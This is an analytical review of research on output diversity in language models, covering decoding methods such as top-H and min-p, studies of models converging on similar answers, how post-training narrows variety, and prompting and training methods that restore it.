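The case for top-H, which limits the entropy of each draw, resembles the original case for min-p. The headline result for top-H is on GSM8K, where Llama 3.1 8B at T = 2 scored 39.35 percent with top-H, 13.72 percent with min-p and 2.65 percent with top-p. The paper's abstract reports the 25.63-point gap between top-H and min-p as an improvement on creative writing benchmarks, but it comes from this mathematics test.

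The min-p score looks too low. Nguyen and colleagues reported 32.15 percent for the same model and temperature with min-p at 0.05, a looser setting that should do worse than the 0.1 used in the top-H paper. In the top-H paper, min-p's accuracy with this model also rose from 48.9 percent at T = 1 to 58.0 percent at T = 1.5, which is odd because more randomness normally lowers accuracy in mathematics. Differences in software or scoring may be responsible. For the other two models at T = 2, top-H scored 6.1 points higher than min-p with Qwen2.5 3B and 0.7 points lower with Phi-3-Mini.

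Results from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, are mixed. On GPQA, top-H beat min-p by about 5 to 6 points at all three temperatures tested, including T = 1. This is top-H's best accuracy result because the lead doesn't depend on the older methods collapsing. On MT-Bench, where an LLM judge scores general conversations out of 10, top-H was ahead at T = 2, but the methods' best scores across all temperatures were almost the same: 7.14 for top-H, 7.11 for min-p and 7.06 for top-p.

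In the creative writing test, three small models wrote stories about first contact with aliens, time running backwards and a mysterious door. GPT-4o scored the stories, with five repetitions per condition. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B, with the published scores averaged over the three prompts.

| Temperature | Top-p | Min-p | Top-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 8.3 |
| 1.5 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 8.3 |
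| 2.0 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 8.4 |

Top-H's best score is about 0.8 points above top-p's best, which is evidence of better writing and not only of robustness. But the methods were not tuned equally. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tried 17 values of top-H's setting, α, on 50 prompts and chose the one that GPT-4o rated highest, using the same judging instructions as in the final test. Top-p and min-p each had one fixed setting, taken from the min-p paper. The three story prompts in the final test were new, so top-H had the advantage of being tuned to GPT-4o's ratings, but not to the test prompts.

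The test also leaves out the most relevant baseline, top-p at a low temperature. Roush and colleagues found that at T = 1, top-H typically allows only one token per step, so its text is often close to greedy decoding. GPT-4o may give higher scores to more predictable prose, and if so, low-temperature top-p might score as well as top-H. And because GPT-4o compared stories from different methods, its "diversity" score doesn't show whether top-H would produce a different story if run again.

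The creativity and coherence labels in Top-H's human study are probably swapped, and the results are more encouraging than the confusing presentation suggests. The 14 doctoral students' ratings are as follows, with the labels corrected and creativity listed before coherence.

| Temperature | Top-p | Min-p | Top-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.78, 7.57 | 5.28, 6.92 | 5.42, 7.35 |
| 1.0 | 5.78, 6.28 | 5.92, 6.21 | 6.42, 6.57 |
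| 2.0 | 7.57, 3.57 | 6.57, 6.00 | 7.07, 6.42 |

Top-p produces both the most coherent text and the most creative text, at opposite ends of the temperature range. Top-H fills the middle of the Pareto frontier and scores higher than min-p on both measures at every temperature. This would be an improvement if it held up, but the leads over min-p (0.14 to 0.50 points) are smaller than the reported margins (0.6 to 1.0), and each condition had only three stories.

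Top-H also has limits at high temperatures. In the earlier experiment by Roush and colleagues, long texts generated with top-H broke down at T = 3, as min-p's did when the program applied the temperature first. Roush co-wrote the min-p paper, but the result is unfavorable to min-p too.

### Comparing methods at equal diversity

To find out whether a method improves the tradeoff, researchers need to compare quality at equal diversity. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this for earlier decoding methods, including temperature, top-k and top-p, across the whole range from cautious to varied text. The methods were about equally good when diversity was the priority, and top-p was best when quality mattered more.

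Some newer studies that measure diversity directly suggest that min-p often reduces it. *Denoising Time Matters* tested four diffusion language models, which repeatedly refine a whole passage instead of adding one token at a time, and its main results cover two of them. On *NoveltyBench* prompts, every truncation method reduced the variety of meaning among these two models' answers, and min-p reduced it the most. For one model, the score fell from 25.8 with normal generation to 24.3 with top-p and 22.3 with min-p. These models work differently from ordinary ones, and the comparison did not hold quality equal. But the pattern matches the earlier finding by Wang and colleagues that min-p improved small models' answers to unusual prompts while making their answers less novel overall. Both results could mean that min-p trades diversity for quality along the existing frontier rather than improving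 the tradeoff.

A fair test would sample several complete stories per prompt and measure both quality and diversity on those stories. It would include low temperatures, because a new method has to beat those settings. Researchers would try the same number of settings for each method and choose among them using different prompts, and preferably a different judge, from those in the final test. They would also check the order in which temperature and cutoffs are applied and turn off any default cutoff, or the baseline may not be the one they intended.

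Human studies would need many more stories than either paper used. In the original min-p survey, the two diversity ratings of plain sampling at the same temperature typically differed by about 0.4 points. With that much noise, reducing the standard error of a difference to 0.1 would take about 17 sets of three stories per condition. Testing three methods at three temperatures would therefore require 459 stories, which is far too many for one person to rate but feasible if each reader rates a few sets.

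## Do language models converge on the same answers?

Language models converge considerably. A model given the same open-ended request many times tends to repeat itself, and models from different companies often give similar answers. In both cases, the answers are more alike than those people give to the same requests. But the comparison used in the best-known study exaggerated the effect. Researchers still disagree about which stage of training causes it.

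### Ten answers from one model

*NoveltyBench* has 1,100 prompts that ought to have many good answers. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 and took the other 1,000 from conversations with ChatGPT. They collected ten separate answers per prompt from each of 20 models, at a temperature of 1, and counted how many were distinct in meaning. Twelve models averaged fewer than three distinct answers per prompt, including every Anthropic and OpenAI model tested and all four Gemini models. The table shows six of the 20 models with their utility scores, which combine novelty and quality.

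| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Small models generally gave more varied answers, but size does not reliably predict variety. GPT-4o gave slightly more varied answers than the smaller GPT-4o mini, and Llama 3.1 405B gave more varied answers than Llama 3.3 70B.

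For a human baseline, eight of the paper's authors answered the 100 prompts they had written. Their answers were more varied than eight answers from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Pro. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, the eight named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers printed in the paper. As names for a gray filly, the people suggested Oolong, Teazle and Greg, among others. Three of GPT-4o's five suggestions were "Silver Mist" or "Silvermist", and a fourth was "Luna Mist". All eight people worked or studied at one university, so a broader group would probably vary more. But they knew what the benchmark was for, which may have encouraged unusual answers.

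Zhang and colleagues note that any one person would probably recommend the same car every time. Their comparison is therefore relevant to what happens when many people consult one model instead of one another, but it doesn't show that a model's answers are less varied than a person's. To find out whether models as a group give less varied answers than people as a group, researchers have to compare different models with different people.

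### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known evidence of convergence between models comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2025 (University of Washington Allen School, 2026). The researchers extracted about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations and chose 100 for their experiments. They sampled 50 answers per request from each of 25 models, with a temperature of 1 and top-p of 0.9, and measured the cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings.

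The average similarity between one model's answers to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Different models sometimes used identical wording. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page about success: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching" to advertise a phone case.

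More randomness did not remove the repetition, and most answers remained similar even with min-p sampling at a temperature of 2. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, describes similar repetition in 50-word stories about a colorful toad that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote at a high temperature.

The paper's main illustration is a chart of 1,250 metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver. They conclude that models from different companies produce the same few ideas, and warn that constant exposure to such output could make human thought more uniform.

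### What does a similarity of 0.8 mean?

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer and colleagues tested these claims on new answers from 15 models and on answers that Jiang and colleagues shared from 43 models. They found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, rather than two clusters. Of the new answers, 80.5 percent compared time to a river, 18.4 percent to a sculptor and 13.6 percent to a weaver. These shares add up to more than 100 percent because some answers offered several metaphors. In the shared answers, rivers appeared in 90.2 percent, thieves were second at 4.5 percent, and weaving appeared in only 3.3 percent. The original chart reduced each embedding to two dimensions, which capture only 25 to 41 percent of the variation in the new data.

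With this correction, the answers look more concentrated, because one idea accounts for 80 or 90 percent of them instead of two clusters having equal shares. But the correction also shows that models sometimes produce the rarer ideas without any special prompt. Time is also an unusually uniform topic. Across twelve topics, including love, travel and food, the most common idea averaged 48 percent of the classifiable answers, and the effective number of ideas was 3.3.

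The more important criticism concerns the null baseline, the similarity that answers would have if the models were not converging. Jiang and colleagues based this on pairs of answers to different prompts, whose similarity is about 0.11. Almost any two sensible answers to the same prompt would exceed that, if only because they share a topic.

Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They identified these pairs by clustering the embeddings for 50 prompts and, separately, by having Claude Fable 5 label the ideas for 15 prompts. The median similarity was 0.72 for the pairs found by clustering and 0.70 for those found by labeling. Jiang and colleagues treat a similarity of 0.8 as a sign of convergence, and 32 percent of the pairs found by clustering and 20 percent of those found by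 labeling passed that threshold.

The original study reports that 61.2 percent of pairs passed the same threshold, even with min-p. That is 1.9 or 3.1 times the rate for different ideas, so some convergence remains under the stricter baseline. The ratio is approximate because the 61.2 percent appears to count average similarities for whole sets of answers rather than individual pairs. Each set also came from a single model, while the different-idea pairs came from a pool of many models, so part of the excess may reflect each model's own style. If all models share a style, the stricter baseline understates convergence, because the shared style also makes their different ideas more similar.

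Another statistic in the original study has the same problem. Jiang and colleagues pooled the 25 models' answers to each prompt, selected the 50 that were most alike, and found that these came from about eight models on average. If every model's answers were distinct from the others', the 50 would all come from one model. If the models were interchangeable, a random draw of 50 would include about 22 of them:

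25 × (1 − (24/25)^50) ≈ 21.8

Eight lies between these extremes, but it is hard to interpret without knowing the figure for 25 different people.

Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models might be following human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts from crowd workers, but discarded the results because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Jiang and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply, though they acknowledge in their paper that embedding similarity may not capture the full range of creative variation.

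The original study therefore shows that models repeat themselves and one another, sometimes word for word, but the reanalysis shows that the study's similarity scores exaggerate how often models repeat the same idea. Only other experiments can show whether people would repeat themselves less.

### Comparisons with people

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) provides a human baseline for other prompts. The researchers took 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages from a public dataset, in which about three volunteers had answered each prompt, and sampled 50 answers per prompt from each of 23 models with downloadable weights. The table combines their averages with the medians from the reanalysis. All the figures use the same OpenAI embedding, but the studies used different prompts, so only the larger gaps are informative.

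| Pair of answers | Similarity | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, two people | 0.66 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different ideas from models | 0.70 to 0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, two models | 0.75 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same prompt, one model twice | 0.86 | Davey and colleagues |

Answers from the same model were 0.20 more similar to each other than answers from different people. Comparing different models with different people is fairer and reduces the gap to 0.09, because slightly more than half of it came from having the same model answer each time. This smaller gap appeared in all 13 languages except Basque, one of the languages the models handled worst.

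Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 gave more similar answers than people did. The other eight all included Gemma 3 270M or Qwen3 0.6B, two tiny models that often wrote incoherently in languages other than English. Their incoherent answers looked diverse, as random words do.

The models' answers were also four times as long as the volunteers', which could affect the scores. When Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters, the gap between one model's answers and different people's stayed almost the same. They didn't repeat this check for the comparison between different models and different people, so the figure of 0.09 is less certain.

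*The One-Word Census* asks models for single words and counts exact matches, so it doesn't need embeddings. It put 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models up to eight times each, including recent models such as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. "Oak" made up 95 percent of the trees named. When the prompt was just to pick a word, 46 percent of the answers were "serendipity".

For 20 of the categories, older psychological studies recorded people's first answers. On average, the most common answer made up 69 percent of the models' answers and 36 percent of the people's. Only 31 percent of people said "oak". For fruit, 14 percent of people said "orange", but only 3 of the models' 828 answers were "orange". When only each model's most frequent answer was counted, the effective number of answers per category was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for people. This last comparison covers only 14 categories,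 but it compares variation across models with variation across people.

The people in those studies were American students around 2004, and they listed as many examples as they could rather than giving one. A more mixed group would probably have varied more. The students' nationality also shows in the one clear exception to the pattern, where 66 percent of them named the United States as a country and the models hardly ever did.

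The models' answers are more concentrated than the frequency of the words in ordinary text would predict. A program that chose among the same answers in proportion to word frequency would give the most popular one 12 percent of the time on average, while the models gave it 63 percent of the time. Models also share second choices. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, they said "mustard" 91 percent of the time.

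Newer models aren't clearly more varied. In the census, successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional, while several recent Claude models became less so. The analysis found no significant trend across the main model families once it separated small models from large ones. Of 25 models that could run with or without reasoning, 22 gave more common answers with it on. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the gap in idea diversity between people and a model's default answers was about twice as large for Gemini 3.1 Pro as for the older GPT-4o.

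### Why models tell similar stories

Results for single words don't show whether whole stories converge. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, took 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, with two popular human stories of 200 to 300 words for each. To reduce the chance that one writer had copied the other, they chose stories posted within 15 minutes of each other. Ten models then wrote two stories per prompt.

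Readers saw a reference story and two others written for the same prompt, and chose which of the two had a narrative closer to the reference. When a model wrote the reference and the choice was between a person's story and a different model's, readers chose the model's story 91 percent of the time. When a person wrote the reference, they still chose a model's story over another person's 73 percent of the time, although this figure comes from only 11 sets of stories. An automatic method used on 53,240 such comparisons gave similar results, choosing the second human story as closer to the human reference only 31 percent of the time.

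A person's story is closer to a model's than to another person's, as one would expect if models write average stories. Suppose that people's stories are points scattered around a center, at an average squared distance V from it. The average squared distance between two independently chosen points is then 2V, but between a story at the center and one of those points it is only V. A model's stories can therefore resemble individual people's stories quite well while varying much less than people's stories do. D K and Hatzel interpret the results for the largest models in this way. The small OLMo models' stories were less like people's but still similar to one another.

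The paper also concludes that a higher temperature and explicit requests for something different don't help much. The evidence on temperature is narrow because the experiment tested only three versions of OLMo 3 7B, at temperatures up to T = 1. A higher temperature did help one version, which had not yet been trained on preferences. At T = 0.2, that version's second story was judged closer to its first than a story from another source was 99 percent of the time. At T = 1, this fell to 77 percent.

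In the other test, each model saw all the earlier stories by the models in its group and had to write one as different from them as possible. Models then repeated themselves less, but their stories were still closer to one another than to people's. This method can't measure how much total variety increased, because each judgment only shows which of two stories is closer. If every model's stories moved further apart by the same proportion, they could still be judged closer in most comparisons.

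### How post-training reduces variety

A base model has completed pretraining but not post-training. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers. Preference training then raises the probability of answers that people or a reward model rate highly. Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that preference training reduces output diversity compared with supervised fine-tuning, although it helps the model handle unfamiliar inputs. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares base models with post-trained ones.

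One proposed cause is the objective of preference training. In a common version, the model seeks a high reward r but pays a penalty, weighted by a number β, for departing from its earlier probabilities. The best solution for an answer y is

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward 0.5 higher. If β is 0.1, the odds in favor of that answer become e^5, or about 148 to 1, so a slight preference almost eliminates the lower-reward answer. If the two rewards were equal, the objective would leave the odds unchanged.

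Reward models seldom give two good answers the same score. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that automatic scores agreed less with the human ratings when the answers were of similar quality. Some of this drop in agreement is inevitable, since near-ties are harder for anyone to rank. But preference training can turn even an arbitrary difference in scores into a strong preference.

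Another explanation is typicality bias, which Jiayi Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025. People tend to like text that feels familiar, so their ratings may reward an answer for being probable as well as for being good. If the reward is the true quality plus α · log p_old(y), the solution becomes

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y)^(1 + α/β) · e^(quality(y)/β)

The exponent sharpens the distribution as a low temperature does, but applies to whole answers instead of tokens. Suppose a base model compares time to a river with a probability of 60 percent, and to a thief or a weaver with 20 percent each. If all three metaphors are equally good and α equals β, training squares the probabilities and renormalizes them, which raises the river's share to 82 percent. If α is three times β, the share rises to 98 percent. Unlike the first explanation, this one predicts a loss of variety even when the answers are equally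 good, and predicts which answer will become most common.

The census also tested models saved after each stage of training, and neither explanation accounts for the largest change it found. The table shows the results for OLMo 3.1 32B. The second column is the share of its answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models. The third is its average entropy, converted to an effective number of answers per category.

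| Stage completed | Match with the most common answer | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 23 percent | 9.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54 percent | 2.5 |
| First preference stage | 58 percent | 2.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 57 percent | 2.1 |

Most of the variety disappeared during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Two smaller models also changed most at that stage. The sample answers used in fine-tuning might themselves have a typicality bias, for example if people or other models chose the most familiar ones, but the census doesn't test this.

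Part of the drop occurs because the base model only continues text and may not answer the question. A second measurement avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to about six popular answers in each category. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent by chance, and fine-tuning did not increase that share. Fine-tuning therefore seems mainly to strengthen preferences that the base model already had. One exception is "serendipity", which the OLMo 32B base model never chose in 199 answers but which made up 14 percent of answers after fine-tuning.

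Preference training may matter more for stories. In D K and Hatzel's experiment, the OLMo 7B version with only supervised fine-tuning repeated itself least and was the only one that temperature affected much. They left out the base model because its stories were incoherent, so their results don't measure how much variety was lost during supervised fine-tuning.

Convergence also depends on how a model is trained. The census compared two DeepSeek models with the same base model. One gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, while the other did so in only 7. At T = 0, the second model's answers were much closer to other models' answers, so its extra variety came mostly from a wider spread of probabilities rather than from different most likely answers.

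These findings don't contradict the earlier result that post-training made OLMo 7B's text more original, because that experiment compared the text with the training data rather than with other answers.

### Does people's writing become more alike?

People's writing can also become more alike when they use these models. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that help from GPT-4 made writers' stories better but more similar. Anderson and colleagues (2024) found that people who brainstormed with a language model had more similar ideas without noticing it. In Padmakumar and He's (2024) experiment, writing with a post-trained model reduced the diversity of content across texts. All three experiments used models that are now old, and a short writing task can't show whether people's ideas remain more alike after they stop using the model.

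## Can a model be made more varied without writing worse?

To some extent it can. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 make a model's answers more varied without lowering their quality, at least as scored by LLM judges. The most effective one randomizes the ideas in a text rather than the choice of tokens. Few studies have checked the results with human readers, and some of the gains require many times as much computation.

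### Rewording the request

The easiest method is to reword the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this because the original Artificial Hivemind study had concluded that models would need different training to become more varied. They compared plain requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", with five rewordings across 12 topics and 15 models, and collected 50 answers for each combination. The first rewording only added the word "creative". The second asked for an original metaphor without clichés, and the third asked the model to take inspiration from an unexpected domain. The fourth told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The fifth told it to work out which metaphor most language models would produce and then take a different approach.

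All five rewordings raised most of the diversity scores. The poet prompt had the largest effect, increasing the effective rank of the 750 answers on a topic from 43.7 to 120.2 on average. It also produced the shortest answers, so longer answers don't explain the increase. But effective rank also rises when a model expresses the same idea in new words, as the ten reworded rivers showed. When a language model labeled the answers by idea, the effective number of ideas per topic rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant.

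The most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent under the strongest rewordings. However, the share of answers that the labeling model couldn't classify rose from 20 percent to between 39 and 45 percent. Some of these may contain new ideas, while others may be too obscure to contain a clear idea. The poet prompt works with any model and adds almost nothing to the cost, but Schaeffer and colleagues didn't measure quality, so nobody knows whether it shifts the Pareto frontier or only moves along it.

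### Asking for several answers

Verbalized sampling, introduced by Jiayi Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) in *Verbalized Sampling*, means prompting the model for several answers at once, with an estimate of how probable each one is. VentureBeat quotes the instruction as "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities, sampled from the full distribution." A program can then draw one answer using those probabilities. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model lists jokes about coffee and gives the first a probability of 0.35, so the program would pick that joke 35 percent of the time.

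Verbalized sampling can help even when post-training has concentrated a model's answers on one joke, because the most typical reply to a request for five jokes is a list of five different jokes. Jiayi Zhang and colleagues report that the method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did, without reducing factual accuracy or safety.

The probabilities may contribute little to this gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions, and measured how much of the range of answers each list covered. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 92.8 percent, and also asking for probabilities reduced this to 87.2 percent. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, asking for probabilities raised coverage slightly, from 92.4 to 93.8 percent. The original verbalized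 sampling prompt, which puts the instruction in the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation), covered 77.6 percent with GPT-4o. A plain request in the same place covered 76.3 percent, so the position of the instruction mattered more than the probabilities.

Another option is to ask the model again with its earlier answers still in the context. Zhang and colleagues tested this method, which they called in-context regeneration, in *NoveltyBench*, using their 100 handwritten prompts with Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro. After each answer, they asked the model for a different one, until they had eight. Each model's answers were roughly as diverse as those of the eight people who had answered the same prompts. Paraphrasing the prompt helped only slightly, as did a system prompt telling the model to give each user a novel answer.

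GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro also scored higher than the people on utility, the benchmark's combined measure of novelty and quality. By that measure the method improves the tradeoff, but a weak new answer can raise utility and can't lower it, so the result doesn't show that the later answers were as good as the first. The model also has to write the answers one after another and process a longer conversation each time. In-context regeneration helps someone who keeps asking for new answers. Its main limitation for the wider problem of sameness is that each conversation still starts with the model's usual answer, so people who each ask once still get similar answers.

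### Gacha Decoding

Models are poor at choosing at random, even from options they have listed themselves. Gacha Decoding, which Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, named after vending machines that dispense random toys, therefore leaves the choice to a random number generator. For a story, it works as follows:

1. The model names up to four decisions that will shape the story, such as the setting, the narrator and the tone.
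2. It lists at least 32 options for the first decision, and the random number generator picks one. Every option is equally likely.
3. The model does the same for the other decisions, with all the earlier choices in view. If the setting is ancient Rome, the options for the plot might include gladiators or a conspiracy in the senate.
4. The model lists eight overall approaches that fit these choices, and the generator picks one.
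5. In a new conversation, the model writes the story from the original request, the choices and the approach.

Eight approaches and 32 options at each of four decisions give more than eight million possible paths, although many would lead to similar stories. The randomness doesn't apply to individual tokens, so it can't put a nonsensical word in the middle of a sentence.

Geng and colleagues compared this with other prompting methods on 50 story requests from real users. A language model described each story's genre, setting, narrator and five other features, and the diversity score is the average of the Vendi scores for these eight features. An LLM judge rated each story's quality from 0 to 20, and the quality-gated score includes only stories that scored at least 95 percent of the average quality rating for direct sampling on the same prompt. The table shows the results for Claude Opus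 4.8, with 256 stories per prompt. The number of calls is how many times a program has to run the model to get eight stories.

| Method | Calls for eight stories | Average quality | Percent passing the gate | Diversity, all stories | Diversity, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 8 | 15.2 | 79.5 | 5.62 | 5.53 |
| Random string in the prompt | 8 | 16.5 | 97.0 | 6.16 | 6.14 |
| Random persona in the prompt | 8 | 15.7 | 83.8 | 8.84 | 8.37 |
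| Verbalized sampling | 1 | 14.1 | 46.8 | 8.31 | 6.91 |
| Plain list of eight | 1 | 11.8 | 19.0 | 9.67 | 5.65 |
| Gacha Decoding | 56 | 17.3 | 97.8 | 11.92 | 11.84 |

Gacha Decoding doubled diversity and also raised quality, so by these measures it improves the tradeoff between them. Quality also rose with GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, but fell from 17.0 to 16.0 with Inkling Large, another downloadable model. With Opus 4.8, verbalized sampling and plain lists raised diversity but lowered quality. With GPT-5.5, verbalized sampling raised diversity from 5.37 to 8.71 and left quality almost unchanged, so its effect on the tradeoff depends on the model.

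One of the judge's ten criteria is how surprising and creative a story is, so an unusual premise could raise the quality score by itself. None of the criteria directly covers contradictions, which could become more common when a story has to satisfy several randomly chosen requirements. The diversity measure also suits Gacha Decoding. Every method's prompt listed the eight features that the measure would use, but only Gacha Decoding could pick features like these at random one by one.

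On ordinary chat requests with Opus 4.8, Gacha Decoding increased diversity but also produced more invalid answers. Gated diversity, which is measured after invalid answers are removed, was 13.12 for Gacha Decoding, 7.87 for lists, 4.10 for verbalized sampling and 1.84 for direct sampling. Someone who can filter the answers therefore gets more variety at the same quality. But the share of valid answers fell from 95 percent with direct sampling to 80 percent with Gacha Decoding, so someone who reads a single unfiltered answer is four times as likely to get an invalid one. The share of valid answers also fell with the other three models. Verbalized sampling more than doubled diversity with no loss of validity on this task, so it is the safer choice for a single answer.

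The paper's headline figure, a 2.4-fold gain in diversity over the next-best earlier approach, compares Gacha Decoding with persona prompting on chat requests. Geng and colleagues treat plain lists as a baseline, but lists did better than personas on these requests, and the gain over them is 1.7-fold. Gacha Decoding needed only about 55 answers to match the diversity of 256 answers from lists. But it makes seven calls per answer, so 55 answers take 385 calls, whereas lists of 32 produce 256 answers in eight calls. The list calls are longer, but for short answers such as slogans, lists probably still take much less computing. For stories, the extra planning is a smaller share of the total work, and lists did badly anyway.

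Gacha Decoding remains diverse even under greedy decoding, where the model has no randomness of its own. With GPT-OSS 120B and 128 stories per prompt, its gated score fell only from 9.44 to 9.20, while verbalized sampling's fell from 4.49 to 0.65 and plain lists' from 1.93 to 0.06. Geng and colleagues explain that these two methods often produced nonsense under greedy decoding, so almost no stories passed the gate. Their scores therefore fell because quality dropped as well as because randomness was removed. For chat requests, where quality fell less, the score for lists still fell from 7.62 to 4.71, while Gacha Decoding's fell from 10.08 to 9.62.

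Further tests with Opus 4.8 suggest that the random number generator and the sequence of decisions both matter. When the model picked from its lists itself, instead of using the random number generator, it favored options near the middle, and gated diversity on chat requests fell from 10.61 to 5.34. When it listed complete plans instead of making one decision at a time, diversity was 7.61. The same degree of randomness doesn't work for tokens. When GPT-OSS 120B sampled from the 20 most probable tokens at each step at T = 3, the gated score for stories was 0.44, compared with 5.25 for ordinary sampling.

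Gacha Decoding needs no access to a model's probabilities or settings, so it works with commercial models that no longer let users change the temperature. However, it needs a model that follows instructions well. Among five Qwen 3.5 models with 2 to 35 billion parameters, those that scored higher on a test of instruction following produced more diverse output with Gacha Decoding, while the raw diversity of directly sampled stories was about the same across the models.

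### Random seeds and personas

A simpler way to use outside randomness is to put it in the prompt. The random-string method in the table gives the model 24 random characters and tells it to base its choices on them. This made Opus 4.8's stories slightly more varied and somewhat better, but it slightly reduced diversity with GPT-5.5 and lowered quality by more than a point with the two downloadable models. A random string has no meaning, so the model has to work out how to turn it into a setting or a plot.

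A persona is easier to use because it already suggests what a story might be about. Personas raised story diversity by more than half with Opus 4.8 and by about a third with GPT-5.5, with no loss of quality. They lowered the two downloadable models' quality by 0.7 and 1.2 points. For the two commercial models, personas shift the frontier modestly at almost no extra cost, although this result again relies on an LLM judge.

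Models can also be trained to use meaningless seeds, a method Nagarajan and colleagues proposed in 2025 and called seed-conditioning. Each training example begins with a random string, and at generation a new string supplies the variety that would otherwise come from random draws at every token. On small artificial tasks, this worked about as well as raising the temperature and sometimes better. *Denoising Time Matters* also cites evidence that randomness in the input can elicit more creativity than randomness in the output alone. The approach is attractive because the seed can determine the idea at the start, so the model can then choose high-probability words throughout. But it requires training, and success on artificial tasks doesn't establish that it improves stories.

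### Rewarding difference in training

Direct preference optimization, a common form of preference training, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. It makes the preferred answer y_w more probable relative to the rejected answer y_l. For each pair, it tries to increase

ℓ = log σ(β log [p(y_w) / p_0(y_w)] − β log [p(y_l) / p_0(y_l)])

Here p is the model's current probability for an answer and p_0 is its probability before this training. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the model responds. Every pair counts equally, so if most of the preferred metaphors compare time to a river, the model mainly learns to write about rivers.

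Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, give each pair a weight that depends on the preferred answer:

loss = −average of (λ_d · diversity + λ_n · novelty + λ_s · surprise + λ_q · quality) · ℓ

The four λ values set how much each score counts. Diversity is the preferred answer's average embedding distance from the other preferred answers to the same prompt. Novelty is how much the spread of meanings among the answer's words differs from the usual spread in those other answers. Surprise is the answer's perplexity under another language model, and quality is its score from a reward model. An unusual answer gains weight only if people preferred it to another answer, so the method doesn't directly reward nonsense.

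An earlier method for creative writing, by Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), weights pairs by the diversity score alone. If the average distances in the earlier set of ten metaphors served directly as weights, a pair in which the thief was the preferred answer would count more than four times as much as one in which a river was. *Diverse Preference Optimization* by Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) keeps the objective unchanged and uses a diversity measure to select the pairs. A pair might contain, for example, a good answer with a rare idea and a worse one with a common idea. According to Ismayilzada and colleagues, both methods increased diversity with minimal impact on quality.

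Ismayilzada and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on about 42,000 pairs of human answers to psychological creativity tests. The resulting models scored higher on novelty, diversity and surprise than GPT-4o and the other commercial models they tested, and quality remained high. Three details weaken the case that the new objective shifts the frontier:

- Ordinary preference training on the same data already beat the commercial models, so part of the gain came from the data.
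- The tests of diversity, novelty and surprise used the same formulas as the training.
- Adding the quality score to the objective raised quality but lowered the other scores, so a tradeoff remained within the method.

*NoveltyBench* provides a more independent test because its measures weren't used in training. The new models had the highest novelty and good quality, but a version that had only learned to imitate sample answers had somewhat higher quality and lower novelty. Compared with that version, the new objective traded some quality for novelty. Human evaluators preferred the new models, especially those trained without the quality score, but the evaluation was small, with 320 comparisons on four sentence-completion prompts. If these were spread evenly over the 20 pairings of models, each pairing had only 16 comparisons, and its win rate had a standard error of about 12 percentage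 points.

The training also made the new models more likely to write unsafe or toxic text, even when the prompt didn't call for it. This may be because the data included answers to tests of malevolent creativity.

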